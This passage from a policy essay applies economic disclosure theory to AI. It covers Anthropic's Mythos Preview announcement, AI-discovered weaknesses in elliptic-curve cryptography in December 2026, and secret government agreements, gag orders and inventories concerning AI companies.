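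The process stops early if buyers aren't sure that a seller has a report. Ronald Dye studied this case in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), and Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon developed it in 1988. Suppose each seller has a report with probability p, and a seller without one can't prove that they lack it. Car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, among both inspected and uninspected cars. A seller with a bad report can then keep quiet and pass for someone who never had the car inspected.

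To work out who keeps quiet, let t be the score at which a seller does equally well by showing the report or hiding it. Sellers without a report make up 1 − p of the market, and their cars have an average quality of 1/2. Sellers who hide a score below t make up pt of the market, and their cars average t/2. Buyers can't tell these people apart, so they value a silent seller's car at the weighted average. At the cut-off, that value equals t:

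t = [(1 − p)/2 + pt²/2] / [(1 − p) + pt]

Multiplying out gives pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0, which has one positive solution:

t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p))

| Chance that a seller has a report (p) | Sellers hide scores below | Share of all sellers who show nothing | Share of silent sellers who are hiding a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
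| 1 | 0 | None | None |

At p = 0.5, most silent sellers have nothing to show, so a seller with a mediocre report can safely stay silent too. At p = 0.9, about two-thirds of the silent sellers are hiding something, and buyers value all of them less.

Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) deals with a different obstacle, the cost of showing the report, which may arise because it helps a competitor. Suppose buyers know that every seller has a report, but showing it costs c. A seller who shows a score of t ends up with t − c. If everyone scoring below t keeps quiet, buyers value a silent seller's car at t/2. The two amounts are equal when t = 2c, so sellers scoring below 2c keep quiet. If the cost is 0.1, only sellers below 0.2 keep quiet, and buyers rightly think badly of them. If it is 0.4, everyone below 0.8 keeps quiet and buyers value their cars at 0.4, so silence is hardly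 bad news. At a cost of 0.5 or more, nobody gains by showing a report.

Real buyers seem to be less suspicious than the theory assumes. The economist Alan Mathios studied sales of salad dressings before and after a US law made nutrition labels compulsory. Low-fat dressings already had labels, but many of the fattier ones did not. The fattiest dressings lost sales after the law took effect, so some shoppers had evidently not assumed the worst about unlabeled bottles. In laboratory games that Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin reported in 2021, players also thought too well of people who withheld information.

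### Applying the theory to AI

None of these economists was writing about AI safety, so this application of their models is not theirs. Here the score is how safe an internal model is, and the report is the developer's test results. Outsiders often don't know whether a developer has a model far ahead of its public ones, so a company with worrying results can pass for one with no such model. If the law made companies disclose that these models exist, a company that then published nothing about safety would look worse than it does now. This argument for disclosing that models exist doesn't depend on anyone having the power to demand the details.

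For this to work, the developer would also have to state whether it had tested the model. Otherwise, a developer with bad results could pass for one that had not run the tests. Developers might even avoid testing. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1985 that a seller may choose not to test a product if the law requires sellers to publish their results. A disclosure law for AI would therefore need to require testing too.

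Several of the theory's assumptions fit AI badly. It assumes that outsiders can check the information, but Cotra objects that a good score on a behavioural test may not show that a model is trustworthy. It also assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as good news. Investors may be pleased to hear that a model is excellent at hacking, while a regulator is alarmed, so a company might disclose the result to impress investors and regret how the regulator reacts.

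The most serious difficulty is that Verrecchia's model assumes the same disclosure cost for everyone, whereas disclosing details about AI probably does the most harm when the capability is most dangerous. Publishing a new way to break into computers could do far more damage than publishing the details of a harmless ability. A company that says nothing more may therefore be careful rather than hiding something shameful. Either explanation could fit Anthropic's refusal to give a parliamentary committee METR's redacted evidence, but the committee's chair took it as a bad sign, as the theory predicts.

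### Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it on April 7, 2026. They were therefore using it by February 24, so it was almost certainly the unannounced model that most employees began using in late February.

The public first learned of the model in late March, when Fortune reported that Anthropic had accidentally left unpublished material, including a draft announcement, where outsiders could find it online. The company confirmed that it was testing a new model and called it a step change in ability. Shares in several cybersecurity firms fell the next day, although investors knew little more than that the model existed and was supposed to be very good at hacking. The leak may have affected the timing of the announcement, but it can't have been the only reason Anthropic made one, since the company had already written a draft.

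In April the company disclosed a great deal about Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. It gave access to about a dozen large organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to some 40 others that maintain important software, so they could look for flaws and fix them first. The company said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In one test on known Firefox flaws, the model wrote working attacks 181 times, compared with twice for its predecessor.

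Anthropic withheld the details of nearly all the flaws because the software's makers had not yet fixed them. For some flaws, it published a hash of its report, the kind of short fingerprint that annawang's proposal would have companies file with an auditor. Once a flaw is fixed, Anthropic can publish the report, and anyone can check that it matches the hash from April. This is a good way to make an existence disclosure believable, because the hash doesn't help attackers and the company can't invent or improve its discoveries later.

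Anthropic also withheld an explanation of why the model was so much better. On the company's capability index, Mythos Preview scored about 8 points above Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. A gain of that size had previously taken about six months. Anthropic attributed the improvement to human researchers and not to help from AI, but admitted that this was "the piece we are least able to substantiate publicly" because the details were sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more information. Others had to guess, and Greenblatt speculated that Anthropic had used about 10²⁷ computing operations to train the model, which would suggest that a larger training run was part of the explanation. This pattern fits Verrecchia's model fairly well, since Anthropic published impressive test scores that gave rivals little to copy and kept back the method, which might have helped them a lot.

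Defenders gained time because they could search their own software with the model before the public had access to it. Governments reacted quickly. Within days, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of large banks to discuss the risk. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model and published its results within about a week. By June, President Trump had signed the order that set up voluntary testing. That month, Amodei wrote that policymakers had become more open to acting, though he worried that their early steps were "at least a year out of step" with AI's progress.

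It is harder to say whether admitting only that the model existed would have achieved as much. The March leak affected share prices, but the bank meeting and the British tests came only after Anthropic published scores and examples. Anthropic had also been talking to US officials in private, so the order of events doesn't settle the question. Still, officials had a much better reason to call in the banks once they knew the model had found flaws in every major browser.

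There is little sign that the announcement made rivals speed up. A week later, OpenAI offered vetted security professionals GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model adapted for defensive hacking work. A week is too short to build such a model from scratch, and OpenAI was already developing a comparable new generation of its own. The announcement might have influenced when OpenAI released its model or how many people it gave access to.

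The announcement attracted intruders. Bloomberg reported in April that a few members of a private online forum had got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, partly by using a contractor's access and partly by guessing where the model was hosted. They reportedly had no plans to attack anyone, and they used the model without copying its weights. Anthropic said it was investigating. The case supports the worry that announcing a model also alerts people who want to break into it. It also shows that the company needed to secure its contractors' accounts before the announcement.

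### Proofs from models nobody can use

Companies sometimes disclose that a model exists because they want credit for something it has done, as Anthropic did with its proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other proofs, according to Mills. The companies could hardly credit these models without revealing them.

A mathematical proof is unusually close to the mechanic's report in the economists' models, because mathematicians can check it without access to the AI model and a company can't pass off a false one for long. Readers therefore learn that the model is at least good enough to have found this proof, but not how many other problems it failed to solve or how much computing power or human help it needed. A company that proves one great theorem has probably tried others, so readers can reasonably assume there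 are failures it hasn't mentioned. They can't infer anything about safety, because a proof contains no evidence about how the model behaves when someone gives it access to a computer network.

These proofs were also a warning about encryption, though probably an unintended one. The encryption that protects most websites depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Anyone who heard that an AI model had solved a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for more than 150 years could reasonably wonder whether AI could solve those problems too. The NSA and two other agencies later made the same connection in a December 2 statement, which said that the models' ability to solve previously unsolved mathematical problems had "real implications" for cryptographic systems.

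The proofs also show rivals that a model this strong is possible. Norbert Wiener made the same point about the atomic bomb. But a finished proof contains few clues about how a company trained the model that found it, and nobody has measured whether the proofs led other developers to change their plans.

### The encryption warning of December 2026

On November 30, The Information reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told researchers to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography. *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) quotes passages from the article in which Chen warned that such a breakthrough could "melt the internet" and named several fields to be careful with, including factoring whole numbers and the discrete logarithm problem. The instruction covered models that only employees could use.

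Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography the same day. New "post-quantum" encryption standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers, are based on the mathematics of lattices. One of the papers described a theoretical attack that would need a quantum computer far beyond any that exists. Anthropic showed the results to outside cryptographers and the US government before publishing them, and the cryptographers concluded that the attack did not threaten the encryption now in use. The papers are a case of content disclosure, and Anthropic later said that they were unrelated to the secret discoveries.

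Those discoveries became public on December 2, when the three US agencies said that American AI companies had disclosed findings "that impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". The agencies did not name the companies or the algorithms, and said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". But in a separate notice, the NSA called the discoveries part of "a significant threat" and told the operators of the most sensitive government networks to switch to post-quantum encryption at once. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). The same day, eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, publicly supported a faster switch, according to Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*.

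The agencies described the secret discovery so vaguely that it was unclear whether they meant the one in Anthropic's lattice papers, as Matishak and Martin (2026) noted in *Feds*. The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, affected other algorithms now in use, and was "not in the same ballpark" as the lattice research. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Whitehouse would not name the algorithms and said his agency had learned of the discovery through classified channels. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

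On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that each had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the main US post-quantum standards. They named no algorithm and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

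### How outsiders worked out the likely target

By the time the two companies spoke, outsiders had already made a fairly specific guess, based on the NSA's advice to network operators about elliptic curves. These are mathematical structures that let a computer publish one number as a public key while keeping another secret. An attacker who could work out the secret number could forge signatures or read messages. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, noticed that the NSA had told operators to look for curves other than two large ones, P-384 and P-521. That included P-256, one of the most common curves on the web. The NSA still accepted P-384 and large versions of RSA, an older system, as stopgaps. Within hours, Valsorda (2026) concluded in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that curves of about 256 bits were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought".

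He also inferred that the attack ran on ordinary computers, because a new quantum attack would be a significant threat only if somebody was much closer to building a powerful quantum computer, and the NSA had mentioned no such progress.

The inference is plausible but not certain. The NSA removed P-256 from its approved list about ten years ago, so it might have been repeating an old rule. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi made this objection the same day, and Matishak and Martin point out that the NSA never said that any algorithm on its list was broken. Other evidence soon followed. On December 3, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken. On the same day, Google's Chrome team announced that from March 15, 2027 the browser would stop trusting website certificates that authorities sign with P-256 keys (*Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in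 Chrome*, 2026). By December 5, the rumours had become specific enough for the mathematician John Cook to ask how strong 256-bit curves would be if the rumours were true (*Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, 2026).

The word "broken" may have misled some readers, because cryptographers use it even for attacks that are too slow to carry out. The best publicly known attack on a good 256-bit curve takes roughly 2¹²⁸ steps. An attack that took 2¹⁰⁰ steps would be more than 200 million times faster and would count as a break, but nobody could carry it out. A well-funded government could probably carry out one that took 2⁶⁴ steps. The public does not know where between these figures the new attack lies, or whether it works on every 256-bit curve.

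People reached their guess partly by elimination, which resembles unravelling. Officials reassured the public about the post-quantum standards, the NSA recommended larger curves as a stopgap, and the Financial Times reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a version of RSA common in online finance. Nobody offered similar reassurance about 256-bit curves, so people suspected those curves. Wang (2026) drew the same conclusion in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* by looking at which systems had not been criticised.

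Officials could have prevented this only by refusing to reassure anyone about anything, as the CIA did when it gave every student the same answer about contacts on campus. But then defenders wouldn't have known what to switch to. When an admission is meant to make people protect themselves, the advice on how to do it will usually reveal some of the secret. A company can admit that it has a stronger coding model without giving such advice, so the details of that model should be easier to hide.

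### Whether the warning helped

The warning gave defenders a reason to hurry. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to switch their own systems in several years, but moved the date up to the first half of 2027. Under an order that President Trump signed in June, federal agencies had until 2030 or 2031 to protect their most important systems. Chrome's deadline will also have a wide effect, because about a quarter of unexpired web certificates come from authorities with the affected keys, according to *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (Hurst, 2026). Nearly all of those certificates would expire before March anyway, so most website owners will need only an ordinary renewal. Britain kept its existing timetable, though Whitehouse said the discovery should end any idea that its deadlines were optional.

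How much time defenders gained depends on when someone else would have found the attack. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, which suggests that a third could too, although they have not said whether they found the same one. The companies made a similar point, writing that "American labs are not the only research labs". The possibility that others will find the attack is a strong argument for warning people early. But neither a warning nor a new standard can protect messages that spies have already recorded and could decrypt later.

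The warning may also have helped attackers. A hostile government with capable AI models now has good reason to use them to attack 256-bit curves instead of dividing its effort among dozens of systems. The two companies tried to limit this risk by restricting access to the findings and adding safeguards to their internal and commercial models. It is far too soon to know whether rival developers have increased their research on encryption, and any that did would have strong reason to hide it.

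The lack of detail left everybody else with conflicting advice. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed. He advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected, which went further than the Financial Times report. *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026) notes that Prince first told people not to ignore the warning, then walked this back and told them to follow the NSA's guidance. Other experts urged calm and said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*).

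Bitcoin also fell sharply. Its owners use a 256-bit elliptic curve to authorise payments, so a practical attack on the curve could let a thief spend their coins. By December 3 the price had reached a two-year low, according to Constantin's *Prince* (2026), an article about the Cloudflare chief's remarks. After the companies' joint statement on December 5, the price rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700, but The Rupture Brief reports that it had lost this gain by mid-afternoon. The companies had reassured people about the post-quantum standards without mentioning elliptic curves, and some investors may have taken the omission as bad news. Prices move for many reasons, though, and a few days of trading aren't enough to show which ones mattered here.

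*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) makes the best case that the government disclosed too little. Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, complains that NIST, the agency responsible for civilian encryption standards, named no algorithm in its only statement and seemed to address only the published lattice work. As Soghoian understands it, people who know the details are sworn to secrecy, so everyone else has to rely on hints that may be wrong. Switching encryption in a panic could cost far more than a planned switch and knock important systems offline. The government could reduce this danger by naming the affected algorithms and keeping the attack secret. Attackers who read the news already had a likely target by December 5, so they would have learned little from an official name, but a hospital's IT department would have known what to replace first.

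One argument for waiting is that an official list would correct any errors or gaps in the rumours for attackers as well as defenders. A few weeks' delay might also let the largest companies protect their users first. But the case for waiting gets weaker as the rumours become more detailed, and the officials and companies who want to wait should have to show someone independent what the delay is achieving.

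Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew. Wang suspects that the agency had known of a weakness in these curves since 2015 and kept it secret to use for spying, until AI models made it too easy for others to find. This is speculation, and only people with access to classified information could confirm it. If it is true, the AI companies turned a deep secret into a shallow one by finding the same weakness. Soghoian thinks the government's review process for software flaws probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption.

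Once someone publishes the attack, outsiders can see how accurate Valsorda's guess was and whether the hints gave attackers a useful start. They will have more trouble judging whether the companies warned people soon enough, since the companies have said only that they made the discoveries "in recent months". Anthropic and OpenAI could publish a hash of each finding now, as Anthropic did with the software flaws in April. The public could then confirm later how much each company knew when it said there was no immediate threat, though a hash posted in December can't prove when the company first made its discovery.

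## Secret agreements and orders between governments and AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI said in December 2026 that they had consulted the US government on what to disclose about their encryption discoveries. Those consultations may have been informal, but governments and AI companies also make formal agreements, some of them secret. Governments can also give companies orders that the companies are forbidden to mention.

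When a government is a party, the democratic argument for disclosure applies directly, because officials are using public power. Telling a regulator in confidence achieves less, because the executive already knows, so the disclosure has to go to someone outside the executive, such as a legislature or a court. But officials can have reasons for secrecy that companies seldom have, such as protecting a military operation.

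### Secret agreements between states

An American president can bind the country to an international agreement without a Senate vote, and well over 90% of US agreements since the late 1930s have been made this way. A congressional subcommittee set up in 1969 discovered that officials had made agreements on military aid and foreign bases without Congress knowing. Congress responded in 1972 with the Case-Zablocki Act, which required the secretary of state to send Congress the text of each agreement within 60 days of it taking effect. If publication would harm national security, the text went only to the two foreign affairs committees, which had to keep it secret.

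*The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements* (Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith, 2020) was the first systematic check of whether the US system for disclosing executive agreements worked. The three scholars examined 5,689 of the one-page memos that the State Department sends to Congress with unclassified agreements, which they had to sue to get. The government's public database contained only 31% of the agreements described in the memos. For nearly 300 of the missing agreements, the scholars' work seems to have been the first public sign that they existed, though none was classified.

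They also found 2,027 agreements in a commercial database for which the department had produced no memo. One was the 2014 security agreement that kept almost 10,000 American troops in Afghanistan. The department had misfiled some memos, including the one for this agreement, so a missing memo doesn't prove that officials hid an agreement from Congress. But the gaps suggest that the department could not reliably say what it had reported.

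The most worrying finding is that the department's treaty office once went at least a couple of years without reporting any classified agreements to Congress. A lawyer in the office discovered the gap, rather than the committees entitled to the agreements. The people Hathaway and colleagues interviewed blamed overwork, and the office at one time had only two lawyers.

Even when reports arrived, congressional staff had no time to study them carefully. One said they relied on outside groups to raise the alarm, but outside groups can't do that about an agreement they don't know exists. This is a problem for the view that AI secrets should go only to an overseer, because the overseer may need a public that knows enough to tell it where to look.

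Congress strengthened the act in 2022. Every month, the State Department must now tell Congress which agreements officials have concluded and which have taken effect, and explain the legal authority for each. It must publish most texts within 120 days. The act now also covers non-binding deals if they could significantly affect foreign policy or if a senior member of either foreign affairs committee asks about them in writing.

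The second of these triggers has already worked. The secretary of state announced an arrangement with El Salvador to detain people removed from the United States. In April 2025, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee asked for the text, and the department included it in its May report, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026). Senator Wyden spent two years warning about Section 215 without obtaining a comparable disclosure. The El Salvador request succeeded because the public knew the deal existed and the law gave one senator the power to demand its text.

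Just Security's early review, *Transparency of International Agreements Under the Revised Case-Zablocki Act*, found substantially more openness after six months. Compliance is still patchy. *International Commitments* (2026), an audit by Congress's watchdog, the GAO, found that the State Department was late in reporting 90 of the 311 agreements and non-binding deals it reported between October 2023 and March 2025. Congress heard about one agreement from November 2024 almost five months after officials concluded it. The department also missed the publication deadline about half the time. The Congressional Research Service points out that the department has met its duty to explain its legal authority for non-binding deals by using the same general statement about the president's powers every time.

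The amended act exempts non-binding deals made under the authority of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. The Defense Department identified more than 6,000 non-binding agreements in response to a lawsuit by the same three scholars, according to the Cato Institute's *Congress Can’t Police Foreign Deals It Doesn’t Know About*. The State Department did report a multilateral understanding on the responsible military use of AI. But if an American intelligence agency made a non-binding deal to share an AI model with an ally's intelligence agency, the act would not require anyone to report it.

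The act also doesn't cover non-binding deals with American companies, because the other party has to be foreign. It could cover a deal between the State Department and the French developer Mistral, but would not cover an identical one with OpenAI.

### Publishing what an agreement requires

One way to limit the damage from disclosure is to publish the obligations in an agreement and keep other details private. In *The Transparency Tax* (*Vanderbilt Law Review*), Woods (2018) separates what a rule requires from the reasons for it, who knows about it and who is behind it. Woods argues that openness makes it harder for people to support the same rule for different reasons. For example, an armed group might agree with the Red Cross to protect civilians, but only if it can avoid looking as though it gave in to foreigners. Woods concludes that officials can be fully open about what the law requires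 and still avoid most of this problem, because each side can give its own account of why it agreed.

A government and an AI developer could publish a promise that a model will never choose a target without human approval. They would not have to disclose why each agreed to it or where the military uses the model.

But the consequences this argument considers are mostly political, so it doesn't show that publishing an obligation is safe for an intelligence operation. Officials may want to hide the obligation itself. If criminals learn that a company has to keep a way into its encrypted storage, they can store their files elsewhere. The argument is therefore more convincing for terms that limit what a government may do than for terms that give it a new ability. It fits well with Manes's view that secret law needs a stronger justification than secret facts.

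### Apple and the order it could not mention

In February 2025, the Washington Post reported that the British government had ordered Apple to maintain a way to access its users' encrypted data. The alleged order was a "technical capability notice", which can require a company to change its service so that the authorities can access data. Apple's Advanced Data Protection feature stores the encryption keys on users' devices, so Apple cannot read the files even if a court orders it to. Later that month, Apple withdrew the feature in Britain. It couldn't say whether it had received a notice, because British law forbids companies to reveal that.

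Apple challenged the government in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance. The Home Office first asked the tribunal to hide even the fact that a hearing was taking place. The tribunal refused, calling this "a truly extraordinary step" (Singh and Johnson, 2025, *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department*). Four days before the hearing, it published the date, a case number and the judges' names, but not the parties. Ten media organisations, a news agency, three campaign groups and five members of the US Congress then wrote in to argue for openness. The listing gave them a hearing to write about, but it was not the only reason they wrote, because the Financial Times had already reported Apple's appeal.

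The Home Office argued that revealing the existence of the claim, its subject or the parties would damage national security. It relied on a long-standing policy of neither confirming nor denying individual notices, the British equivalent of a Glomar response. Apple replied that court cases should be public unless there is a compelling reason for secrecy, and that the government was exaggerating the danger. The judges had to accept the government's assessment of the danger unless it was irrational or legally flawed.

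The judges still ruled against it in April 2025 and made public the "bare details of the case", which were that Apple was suing the home secretary over the power to issue these notices. They gave their detailed reasons only in a private judgment, and said nobody should take the ruling as a sign that the press reports were right or wrong.

This was an unusual form of existence disclosure, because the lawsuit was public but the order was not. The tribunal therefore planned to hear much of the case on "assumed facts", according to Privacy International's *Our case against UK Government's secret surveillance orders to be heard*. Lawyers would argue whether a notice like the reported one would be lawful, without anyone officially confirming that it existed. Privacy International and another campaign group, Liberty, had brought their own claim alongside Apple's.

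In August 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. In October, the Financial Times reported that the British government had issued a new order in September. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026.

In February 2026, Britain's information regulator let the Home Office refuse to say whether it held information about the notice (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). The regulator relied on an exemption for information about the security services, which does not require anyone to weigh the public interest.

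The tribunal took a different view on November 19, 2026, and confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. The Home Office again said that confirming it would harm national security, while Apple and the campaign groups said that everyone already knew about it. The judges noted that anyone could find out by asking Google's chatbot. Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) set out how much of the information had come from official sources, including a Times report that "Home Office sources" had confirmed the order. *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges found that ministers, senior officials or special advisers had authorised briefings to newspapers. The government had also let Apple brief the US vice president and attorney general, but not Congress.

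The notice's content is still secret, although the judges said some details might not need to stay secret. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027, and the tribunal can now decide two of Apple's five arguments entirely in public. One is about whether the power covers interception outside Britain, and the other is about whether the government can use it to control how much security a company offers. Liberty (2026) had asked for confirmation so that the case could proceed on actual facts.

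The confirmation came 21 months after the first press report. It depended heavily on officials having already revealed the secret, which a court then refused to protect, as with the CIA's drone records. The ruling would not help expose an order that nobody leaks. If the government had to publish the number of notices in force each year, people would at least know that it was using the power, without the government having to name Apple.

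### Canaries and other signals

Some companies have tried to get round gag orders with a "warrant canary". The company publishes a standing statement, such as "We have never received a national security letter", and removes it when a letter arrives. Readers who notice the removal can infer why, although the company has not told them.

Reddit published a statement of this kind in early 2015 and left it out of its next annual report. When users asked why, its chief executive, Steve Huffman, said he had been advised not to say anything one way or the other. Riseup, an email provider popular with activists, let its canary lapse in late 2016, and many users feared it had received a sweeping surveillance order. In February 2017 Riseup said it had received two sealed FBI warrants, both about extortion.

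The legal theory is that a government can sometimes make a company stay silent but usually can't force it to lie, so it can't make the company keep publishing a false statement. No American court is publicly known to have ruled on this. A judge could decide that removing the statement reveals the order as clearly as announcing it would. The Twitter case makes the theory look weaker, since the court let the government stop a company from reporting that it had received zero orders of a particular type. British law is stricter still about technical capability notices, because it bans companies from disclosing in any way that one exists.

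Canaries are also crude. Riseup's users could tell that something had happened but not how serious it was, and a company can use each canary only once. A company may also drop the statement without having received an order, for example because a cautious lawyer advised it to. Apple said in 2013 that it had never received an order under Section 215 and later stopped saying so, but the US government had changed the reporting rules in between.

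Changes to a product can reveal more about a secret order than a warrant canary can. When Apple withdrew its encryption feature in Britain, it all but confirmed the reports. The America First Policy Institute recounts that Anthropic withdrew Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from all users in response to a Commerce Department letter restricting them in June 2026, so the public could see that something was wrong. Customers would notice nothing if a secret order covered a model that only employees could use. Rules requiring disclosure that an order exists therefore matter more for such models than for public products.

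A company can also signal a secret order to one powerful customer and nobody else. In October 2025, the Guardian, working with two Israeli news outlets, reported on a $1.2 billion contract from 2021 under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. According to leaked documents, Israel wanted to know if the companies gave its data to a foreign court or agency under a gag order. The companies were to send Israel a small payment within 24 hours, and the amount would identify the country by its telephone code. A payment of 1,000 shekels meant the United States (+1), and 3,900 meant Italy (+39). If the gag order prevented the companies from identifying the country, they were to pay 100,000 shekels to signal only that they had handed over data.

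Amazon said it had no process for getting round its confidentiality duties under lawful orders. Google said the idea that it would evade its legal obligations was "categorically wrong". Israel's finance ministry denied making companies break the law. These replies don't settle whether the contract contained the clause, and nobody has publicly shown that either company made such a payment.

A canary gives everyone a little information, but if the report is right, the companies would have used these payments to tell one government exactly what a foreign judge had ordered them to hide. The clause was a deep secret, because the courts whose orders it was meant to defeat did not know it existed. A rule requiring companies to disclose the existence of any promise to alert a customer about sealed orders would have exposed it, and it is hard to think of a legitimate interest that this would have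 harmed.

### What is known about governments' dealings with AI companies

For most AI arrangements that have come to light, the public knows that an agreement or programme exists, and sometimes who takes part, but not what it permits.

| Arrangement | What the public knows | Who knows more | What an existence rule could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon contracts | The main suppliers and a few of the terms | The department, the companies and members of Congress who ask | A list of classified AI contracts, with the kind of limits each one sets |
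| Testing agreements | That they exist, and some results | The testing institutes and other agencies | Notice, after a delay, that officials tested a model and asked for changes |
| June 2026 presidential memorandum | That it exists and its general purpose | National security agencies | Notice of partnerships with companies under it |
| US national security uses of AI | That public inventories leave them out | The agencies and their overseers | The number of uses left out |
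| EU police and migration uses | That part of the register is closed | The European Commission and national authorities | The number of entries, by country and purpose |

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In the summer of 2025, the Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The public knew the contracts existed but learned little about what the military could do with the models.

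More details came out when one of the deals broke down. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon refused to accept restrictions on lawful uses. In early 2026 it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September, and The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case. A California court had found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

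People could debate these limits only because the two sides argued in public. If Anthropic had quietly agreed to drop them, the public would still have known about the contract, but hardly anyone would have known that its most important term had changed. To reveal such a change, a disclosure rule would have to cover the existence of limits and any decision to remove them, as well as the existence of the contract.

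OpenAI's experience suggests that publishing such terms is feasible. At the height of the dispute, it made its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks and published excerpts. Critics objected that the wording left too much room for domestic surveillance, and within days the company announced stronger language. The excerpts revealed obligations without exposing any operation, which supports Woods. But a company chooses which excerpts to publish, and outsiders can't tell how the unpublished clauses affect the published ones.

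Officials have a much better case for hiding particular uses. In February 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the military had used Claude in the January raid that captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. Announcing that use in advance could have endangered the soldiers. Confirming afterward that the military had used an AI model would have carried less risk, and would have given legislators a reason to ask how it was used.

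### Testing agreements and the June memorandum

In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests unreleased models, and the British government has published the text of general memoranda with several developers.

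The public therefore knows that testing happens, and developers often mention it when they release a model. But the public usually doesn't know which unreleased models officials are testing or whether they have asked a company to change one. Under President Trump's voluntary testing scheme of June 2026, the National Security Agency and other agencies use a classified set of tests to decide which models are covered. Because the threshold is secret, outsiders can't work out whether a model should have qualified.

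The strongest objection to disclosing these tests is that they are voluntary, so a company might stop offering models early if every test led to headlines. The D.C. Circuit had roughly the same fear when it let the NSA stay silent about its dealings with Google. But developers have announced their own testing agreements and kept taking part. A delayed notice that officials tested a model before release would add little to what companies already volunteer. Such a notice would be more useful for models that never go on sale, because companies publish no launch documents for them.

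Less is known about what will follow from National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which Trump signed on June 5, 2026 to direct how the national security agencies use AI. A companion memorandum on the security of government systems followed a week later. Together they tell agencies to form partnerships with willing companies to protect advanced AI from foreign theft, according to the America First Policy Institute. That aim is sensible, and a company might reasonably hide how its defences work. But a partnership could also give an agency early access to a model or influence over who else may use it. Congress could require notice of each partnership and its general purpose, perhaps immediately to its intelligence committees and after a year to the public.

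### Inventories with gaps

The US government also publishes lists of its own uses of AI. An executive order from 2020 and a law from 2022 require most federal agencies to keep these lists. The 2024 lists contained more than 1,700 uses, from sorting veterans' medical records to detecting smuggled goods. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to list their uses, and other agencies can leave out classified ones.

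The rules show that the gap exists but not how big it is. To address this, a 2024 White House memorandum, since replaced, told agencies to publish totals for some of the uses they did not list individually. Publishing totals should be fairly safe, as it seems to be for patent secrecy orders. An adversary could do very little with the knowledge that the Pentagon had 900 uses of AI instead of 600, but legislators could ask why the number had risen.

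The European Union has gone further by making agencies register uses that the public can't see. The AI Act provides for a database of high-risk AI systems, most of it public. Systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control, such as software that estimates whether an asylum seeker poses a security risk, go into a closed section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can read. Systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes don't have to be registered, because the Act doesn't apply to them.

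The closed section is better than a bare exemption, because a regulator can compare the entries with what it finds when it inspects a police force. It does little for an asylum seeker, who may not know that software was involved in the decision and so has no reason to challenge it. Publishing the number of entries for each country and purpose would help lawyers and journalists work out where to start asking. A smuggler would learn only that some border agency uses the software, not how to fool it.

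## Can a disclosure rule be written and checked?

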